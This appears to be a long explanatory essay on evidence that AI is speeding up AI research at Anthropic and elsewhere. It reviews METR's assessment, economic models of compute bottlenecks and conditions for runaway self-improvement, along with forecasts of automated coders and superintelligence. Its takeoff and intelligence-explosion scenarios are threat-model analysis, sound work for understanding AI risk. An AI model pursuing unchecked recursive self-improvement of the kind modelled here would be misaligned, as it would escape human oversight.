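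METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic's February risk report used an earlier staff survey. METR thought the results were weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them and people's general difficulty in judging their own speed.

The best-known evidence of that difficulty is METR's early-2025 study, which randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. On average AI slowed the developers down by about 20%, though they thought it had sped them up. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

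According to Kwa, developers' preference for using AI had become too strong by 2026 for the randomised trial to be repeated. Suppose a developer has one task that would take ten hours by hand and one hour with an agent, and another that takes two hours either way. If she enters only the second task in a trial, because she doesn't want to risk having to do the first by hand, the trial will find no speed-up. METR gathered new data on developers in early 2026, but this kind of selection would make any measured speed-up too low.

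METR (2026) also tried a method that needs no group working without AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures apply only to work done with Claude Code, and METR regards them as an upper bound on the productivity gain.

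A trial underestimates how much AI helps because it leaves out the tasks where AI helps most, while an analysis of transcripts overestimates it by including many tasks that people would otherwise have skipped.

### From eight times the code to more than twice the research

Kwa tried to avoid both problems by working backwards from Anthropic's code output. He wanted to estimate uplift, which is how many times more a researcher produces with AI help than without it. In the simplest version of his argument,

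uplift = (growth in code) ^ (share of time spent coding before AI) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which the formula assumes is 1. If it were 0, extra code would add nothing without more of all the other work.

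Nobody knows the true elasticity for AI research, but Kwa found that it makes surprisingly little difference.

| Elasticity | Growth in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers will respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. Their code output could then have grown eightfold only if coding became about 23 times as fast, which leaves far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup would explain the same growth. The larger speedup in the first case nearly offsets the lower value of extra code, so the overall gain in research productivity is similar in both cases.

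They cancel this well partly by coincidence. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that

change in ln(uplift) ≈ s(1 − s) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (elasticity − 1)

where M is the growth in code and s is the original share of time spent coding. The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, which means that M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close. The estimate will become less certain as code output grows. At 20 times the code, the same model gives an uplift of 4.5 for an elasticity of 1 and 6.0 for an elasticity of 2.

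Kwa's model also seems to rule out a strict bottleneck outside coding. If extra code were useless without more thinking, even instant coding could at most double research output, so researchers could use at most twice as much code, but they wrote eight times as much. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times as fast or that people now spend under 17% of their time on it.

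As a reader of Kwa's post pointed out, however, this holds only if nobody writes useless code. If judgement were the bottleneck and writing code had become almost effortless, researchers might produce lots of code that does little for their research. The eightfold rise therefore can't rule out a bottleneck in judgement without separate evidence that the code was worth writing.

The table shows how the estimate of 2.8 changes if one of the other assumptions fails. Kwa calculated the third and fifth rows, and the other rows come from his simple formula.

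| Assumption | What might be true instead | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Coding took half of researchers' time | It took a third | 2.0 |
| AI uses as many lines as people do for the same function | It uses 1.83 times as many | 2.1 |
| AI speeds up all code equally | It speeds up high-stakes code much less | 2.3–2.7 |
| Extra code is useful | Half is nearly worthless, and AI also uses 1.5 times as many lines | 1.6 |
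| AI helps only with coding | It also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 |

The first assumption is especially uncertain, and Kwa himself says a thorough analysis should vary it. If some of the time counted as coding was spent understanding the experiment, as one of Owen's interviewees argued, the true share is lower.

The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. It is based on ten developers and has a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and he doesn't think newer models write much wordier code than earlier ones.

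The fourth row is based on an objection from Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks the real increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold, in which case the argument fails. He also doubts that any single measure can show what is happening at this stage, and worries about whom Anthropic counts as a contributor. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, lower than the 2.8 his simple formula gives.

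The argument is a good reason to take an uplift of around 2 seriously, but it can't show whether the true figure is higher or lower. Kwa says Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least some of the doubts about the value of the new code.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Uplift matters for AI progress only if it leads to better models. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and that the gains were mostly in engineering execution rather than research judgement. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

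The private version of that report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97.

METR's staff had seen the private version because they spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half people's working time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

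The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

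Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. That explanation no longer works when recent internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

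Benchmarks may also give a narrow picture of progress. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, it found none in its index based on one programming test, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If Anthropic has aimed its own reinforcement learning at the tasks in its index, progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

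### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The acceleration that Epoch AI found on other measures coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with models that use more computation before answering. Those changes could have raised scores even if agents had done none of the research.

METR guesses that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but it calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

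The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined METR's two figures into one. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer, since 80% of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The estimate is derived from METR's figures rather than measured separately, so if the 80% is wrong, the 1.7 is wrong too.

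It still surprised the people who made it, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues also stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because employees are only one of the inputs to progress.

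Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. His concern is the compute that researchers use for experiments. If agents let researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy the chips to run those tests. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt,

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

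Doubling both labour and experimental compute doubles the pace, and labour accounts for 55% of that doubling. If the 80% that METR credits to AI includes the effect of extra experimental compute in these proportions, AI's direct share falls to 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that this share is less than half.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI agents could use them, then in one sense AI caused the whole speed-up. But separating the effect of the agents from the effect of the chips matters for predicting what would happen if chips were in short supply. Better models also bring in money for chips. Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so AI's commercial success, rather than its use in research,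 may account for some of the added compute.

Whether AI gets the credit for faster progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

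In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records, rather than companies' private data, to look for signs that language models had sped up discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Counting discoveries over time doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed. But the count also rises when more people join a search or spend more on it, so separating faster research from greater effort requires a record of the effort too. The count also leaves out discoveries that companies have kept secret.

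### Judgement, compute or human review

Code output at Anthropic has grown about eightfold, while AI progress seems to have less than doubled in speed. Ordinary assumptions can explain this gap, so it need not indicate a serious bottleneck. If coding was half of research work, eight times the code is equivalent to 2.8 times the research labour under Kwa's simple formula. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.8 times the labour then gives 1.8 times the pace of progress, with compute held at its usual trend.

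The result is close to the AI Futures Project's 1.7, but this is weak support for either formula. The exponents are rough guesses, and the code figure is from spring while the estimate of progress runs into autumn. Still, the gap could arise without any one part of research having stalled.

Anthropic says human review has become a new bottleneck because agents write code faster than people can read it. Code that passes automatic tests still needs review. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of a set of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

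Reviewing code is different from judging research, because a reviewer may confirm that an experiment runs correctly without asking whether it was worth running. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important. But a backlog would also build up if chips or reviewers were scarce, so the backlog alone doesn't show what the bottleneck is.

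Companies could tell the three explanations apart with data they probably already have, together with some fairly simple trials.

| Possible bottleneck | What the records would show | A trial that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Researchers run more experiments, but a smaller share lead to changes the company keeps | Give equal compute to experiments chosen by leading researchers, other researchers and agents |
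| Compute | Experiments are ready to run but wait for chips | Give some teams more chips without adding staff |
| Human review | Finished code waits for someone to approve it | Let AI approve low-risk changes for some teams, then compare speed and later faults |

Records of waiting times would be the easiest to interpret. Judgement is harder to measure because a lower share of successful experiments doesn't necessarily mean worse choices. If experiments take less work to write, it makes sense to try less promising ideas, and more of those will fail. Comparing the gains from each chip-hour would be fairer, but it would still leave out the value of a failed experiment that changes what the researchers do next.

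The main bottleneck may also differ between teams, which a company-wide average could obscure. People tuning chip routines can test many changes quickly and might be waiting mostly for review, while people planning the next large training run need a lot of compute to answer each question.

METR saw more of the relevant evidence than any other outsider, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of particular bottlenecks. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A shortage of chips could still be limiting research now, since progress can speed up as the supply of compute grows. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which would raise the pace of progress about 1.6 times under Greenblatt's formula even if researchers became no more productive.

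## Models of how much automating research would speed up progress

Greenblatt's formula multiplies a power of research labour by a power of experimental compute, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. This assumption makes little difference while AI has only doubled or tripled labour, but it greatly changes forecasts in which AI multiplies labour a thousandfold.

### A ceiling set by compute

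Economists often use a more general formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and α sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so when ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula is like Greenblatt's. If ρ is negative, whichever input is scarce holds back progress.

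Suppose K and L both start at 1 and α is 0.5, so Y also starts at 1. Now let labour grow without limit while compute stays the same. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace of progress approaches

highest pace = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

If ρ is −1, progress can at most double. If ρ is −0.2, it can become 32 times as fast.

| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
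|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The first row is the same as Amdahl's law for a job in which labour takes half the time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy that range from −1.2 to −0.15. Those values put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

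AI researchers disagree at least as much. Five people told Forethought how much faster progress would be with 900 times the labour, and their answers included 3.3 times and 20 times. In this formula, 3.3 times corresponds to a ρ of about −0.56 and a ceiling of 3.4, while 20 times corresponds to a ρ of about −0.07 and a ceiling of roughly 20,000.

### How better judgement raises the ceiling

Agents that write code faster add to L, so they run into the ceiling. Better judgement works differently, because it gets more out of the same chips. If T stands for taste, measured as a multiplier on compute as Jaffe and Sherburn do, the formula becomes

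Y = [α(TK)^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the highest pace becomes T × 2^(−1/ρ). Doubling taste therefore doubles the ceiling, whatever the value of ρ.

In the harshest row of the table, where ρ is −1, progress becomes twice as fast if agents multiply research labour by 1,000, and another thousandfold increase adds almost nothing. But if taste also doubles, progress becomes four times as fast as at the start, and with ten times the original taste it becomes nearly 20 times as fast.

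The benefit of better taste also depends on labour. With ten times the taste and no extra labour, progress is only 1.8 times as fast, because there isn't enough labour to run the better experiments. At the starting point, a 10% improvement in taste speeds up progress by about 5%. Once labour is abundant, the same improvement speeds it up by nearly 10%. Automating coding therefore makes improvements in taste more valuable, while further coding gains add less.

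Nobody knows how high T can go. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That figure covers all of a researcher's skills, not only the choice of experiments. TasteVal's best model has a multiplier of 2.3 relative to experts, but only on small problems that run on one chip. Some experiments must also be necessary even with perfect judgement. If researchers build taste by watching experiments, a shortage of compute will also slow the growth of T.

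### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They reasoned that a company will buy more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and that the size of its response shows how easily compute replaces people. If σ is the elasticity, then

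ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

Fitting the equation to 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value there is no ceiling, and a company with enough researchers could manage with very little compute.

Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. It replaces compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute for its main training runs. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour contributes nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

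The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of arithmetic falls tenfold while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If the relevant price is the falling price of arithmetic, this shift means they were replacing expensive people with cheap chips, but if it is the rising price of a full-size experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

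Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer. That counts against the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is correct.

The data are also too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The second version therefore treats the number of large experiments as constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect it tries to measure. Other estimates of the ratio look very different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio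 would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The employee counts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and websites such as Glassdoor. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because 0.89 is below 1, the pace of progress would have a ceiling after all, at more than 300 times the starting pace if α is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results as qualitatively similar.

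The equation treats all labour as alike, so even with perfect records from these years, it can't show what happens when researchers become smarter or think faster, which matters most for automation.

### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's replies

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a shortage of compute would end one before software became ten times as efficient. They cite a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research is similar, ρ is about −0.4 and progress could never become six times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find, so the pace would start to fall once it neared that ceiling.

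The most convincing of Davidson's replies is that economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of only about two, so using their estimates to find the ceiling requires extrapolation. In the formula above, doubling labour makes progress 33% faster if ρ is −1 and 40% faster if ρ is −0.2. These would be hard to distinguish in real data, yet the ceilings are 2 and 32. But this shows only that the ceiling is harder to estimate, and the true one might be lower than the factory data suggest.

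Davidson also argues that companies can reorganise. Estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher when they cover longer periods, perhaps because businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A company with millions of AI researchers might at first have nothing useful for most of them to do, then shift to research that needs more thought and less compute. Factories take decades to adapt like this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding the new methods requires experiments.

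Davidson next replies that research depends on the number of experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can test twice as many ideas. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that for the past ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so companies can run fewer experiments near full size, yet algorithms have kept improving.

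That record is less reassuring if the improvements depended on growing compute. As Gundlach and colleagues found, the largest known gains were much bigger at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is now the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A catches up with T, after which even a brilliant new one does nothing until the company has more chips. The experiments of the past decade may have been fewer, but they were also far larger, and nobody has seen what happens when their size stops growing.

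Davidson's last main argument is that a low ceiling on the speed-up is hard to believe, because an unlimited number of extremely capable researchers could improve every part of the software, design much better experiments and stop bad ones early. He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold doubtful, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. Forethought's own interviews give this limited support. Only one of the five researchers clearly expected more than a tenfold speed-up, though that speed-up was from copies no more skilled than existing staff.

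Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will bring the equivalent of at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. He thinks a shortage of compute is more likely to stop runaway progress in its later stages than to prevent it from starting.

### Three imaginary companies

A well-known thought experiment is meant to estimate the speed-up without assuming a value of ρ. It compares three companies that use the same total compute.

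| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company | A mixture, including some of the best | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them 50 years of thinking time, and their chips are 50 times slower relative to their thinking. The people who proposed the comparison expect that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves in its week. They argue that a similarly large gain in labour should speed up progress by about as much as this loss slows it. They conclude that the automated company would progress at least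 10 times as fast as the normal one, and guess about 20 times.

The argument assumes that cutting labour slows progress by about as much as adding labour speeds it up, and people who believe in a compute bottleneck deny this. With a ρ of −0.4, dividing labour by 50 makes progress 14 times slower, but multiplying it by 50 makes progress only 3.5 times faster. Someone who accepts Epoch AI's estimate can therefore agree that the slow company would make far less progress, yet expect a much smaller gain from the automated one.

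Its proposers reply that there is no particular reason to think extra labour stops helping at today's balance of labour and compute. Aliens who think more slowly than we do could also argue that extra labour wouldn't help their research, and they would be wrong if the next step up took them to our level. This is a reason not to assume that a ceiling is close, but it doesn't show where the ceiling is.

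Critics add that the slow company would fail partly because it would be using methods suited to today's mix of people and chips. A company that suddenly had 625,000 chips per researcher would waste most of them. A company that had always had that many would have automated its experiments and learned to train models in a day. A fair comparison would use that second company, but it's very hard to guess how well it would do.

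When there are many researchers, they also duplicate one another's work. One critic suggested that 1,000 research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. The proposers reply that even under the largest penalty for duplication they have seen economists use, having 50 times as many researchers would help about as much as making them five times as fast. The automated company would still have its advantages in speed and ability.

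### When progress feeds on itself

The ceiling limits how fast progress can go at a given level of compute. Whether progress keeps accelerating is a separate question, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Whitfill and Wu describe this with

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. Research effort combines compute and labour as before. Once AI can replace human researchers, labour grows along with A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If nothing else changes, the condition for a runaway depends on the elasticity.

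| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for a runaway |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

In the first case, fixed compute eventually stops research effort from growing, so progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a value implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off runaway progress.

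Davidson points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they multiply the number of useful experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, both inputs grow together and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 at any elasticity. But if experiments have to be near full size, their number stays the same, because better algorithms make the largest training run and the experiments more effective by the same factor. The disagreement again depends on how reliably small experiments predict large ones.

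Epoch AI has made a rough estimate of the return to research inputs in the middle case, where the elasticity is 1. It combined growth in OpenAI's compute spending and staff, giving compute two-thirds of the weight, and compared the result with estimates of how fast training efficiency had risen. Doubling all the inputs had roughly doubled efficiency, which is close to the threshold for a runaway. But if compute stops growing, only the remaining third of the inputs can increase, and the return falls to about a third of what a runaway needs. These figures leave out research done outside the company, so the true return may be higher.

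### Measuring the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to state the condition in quantities that AI companies could measure. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. It happens when

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of AI capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

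They set the first term to 1 because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks, where an efficiency gain of about 15% has raised the score by one point. The acceleration therefore continues only if each additional point raises research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's researchers later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high.

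The 9% is an average over more than a year in which agents improved greatly, so the latest point may have had a much larger effect than the first. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But that growth rate may not be consistent with the other estimates, because it implies that each unit of efficiency added less to the index than Cunningham and colleagues assume. The threshold would be higher if research inputs are now growing faster than efficiency, because the return to research would be lower. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

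Jaffe and Sherburn argue that the calculation leaves out taste, because it counts only the benefit of more capable AI researchers and not their better use of chips. In TasteVal's results since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index, or risen about 15% per point. A company that spent its whole research budget on AI-directed experiments would therefore almost reach the threshold through better taste alone.

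A real company also has to pay for the AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that a fully automated company would pass the threshold for most of the values of a more capable AI researcher that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the budget still went to people, the company would pass only for the upper half of those values, and it would never pass if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments seem to take a large share of spending today, so a company that still relied heavily on people would probably fall short. The 15% is also uncertain, because the trend's 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22% per point.

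Acceleration can also be temporary. If two processes each account for half of a company's training costs and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double, by Amdahl's law. Progress on that process might accelerate for a while, but the other would soon account for nearly all the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. If decisions about data or architecture are harder to automate than work on chip routines, progress could speed up and then slow once the routines are close to their limit.

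These conditions all assume that compute is fixed, but companies with better models also earn more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop adds to the one from software, so progress could keep accelerating even if software improvements alone were not enough to sustain it. The second loop is slower because it depends on sales, investment and construction. Construction can also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

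Two of the economists later wrote in a research note for METR that none of the evidence for a particular bottleneck was overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration and described their estimates as a very loose first draft.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses these ideas in a forecasting model that treats coding and research taste separately. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

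The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The original model estimated its arrival from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time people need for the same task. This required guessing how long a task an AI would have to complete to qualify as an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added another method, which takes how much AI speeds up software engineers, subtracts one, and extrapolates the result. For example, if engineers go from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast, that quantity doubles from 0.5 to 1, and two more doublings would make them five times as fast.

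The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has taste equal to the best human researcher's and makes human researchers unnecessary. The length of this stage depends on how much coding automation speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding is first automated, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

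Coding matters less and less because experiment compute becomes the limit. In the model, the fastest runaway progress comes from taste alone. Each improvement in AI makes its taste better, but the next improvement also takes more research effort. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one after it needs 1.3 times as much effort. If each also makes taste 1.5 times as good, the next two take about 10 and 9 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each makes taste only 1.2 times as good, they take about 13 and 14 months, and progress slows unless the company gets more compute.

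Results from the first version of the model, from December 2025, ranged from superintelligence within months of a Superhuman AI Researcher to runaway progress that stopped for lack of compute. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, gave a 30% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year. The model has no separate treatment of data, on the assumption that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data properly would probably make his forecast dates a little later. If Lambert is right that finding out what data a model lacks takes slow exploratory work, not modelling data separately could be a serious omission.

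### Putting TasteVal's trend into the model

Until October 2026, the model's creators based its figures for taste on their own judgement. In his August settings, Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that taste would double about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with their figure of 4.6 points and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
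|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a runaway from taste alone | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that these are "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues for years, that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast, and that results on one chip carry over to the largest companies. The 95% interval for the doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so the data are consistent with Kokotajlo's original 8. The exercise does show that the forecast is sensitive to how fast taste improves, since changing that one setting moved the median date by more than a year and a half.

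The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts much further. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of one before 2029. They estimate that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario.

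This revision rests on METR's uncertain estimates for one company, from which we can't tell whether coding or taste produced the speed-up. But it is strong evidence against some earlier, more cautious forecasts. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. One company has probably already achieved a good part of that speed-up.

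### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Epoch AI thinks researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and arguments, and has proposed three experiments. The first would measure how much of the progress in software comes from data. Patel and Han have since tried this with small models. The second would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful innovations they produce. The third would test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also work in large ones, which would help determine whether research needs experiments near full size. Only a company that can afford the largest runs could do that test properly.

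Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as compute, using AI agents as the extra labour because people are expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help to show how much each input is worth today, but wouldn't help much in estimating the ceiling, because managers would have to distinguish a 33% gain from a 40% one.

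With agents, a company can run a more informative trial by giving one team 10 or 100 times as much AI labour while holding its chips fixed. If ρ is −1, going from 10 to 100 times the labour would raise the team's pace only from 1.8 to 2.0 times the original, compared with 2.8 to 6.0 times if ρ is −0.2. In a second group of teams, leading researchers could choose the agents' experiments, to measure how much taste adds when labour is plentiful. The trial might still underestimate the long-run benefit of extra labour, because a team suddenly given 100 times as many agents would need time to find better ways of using them.
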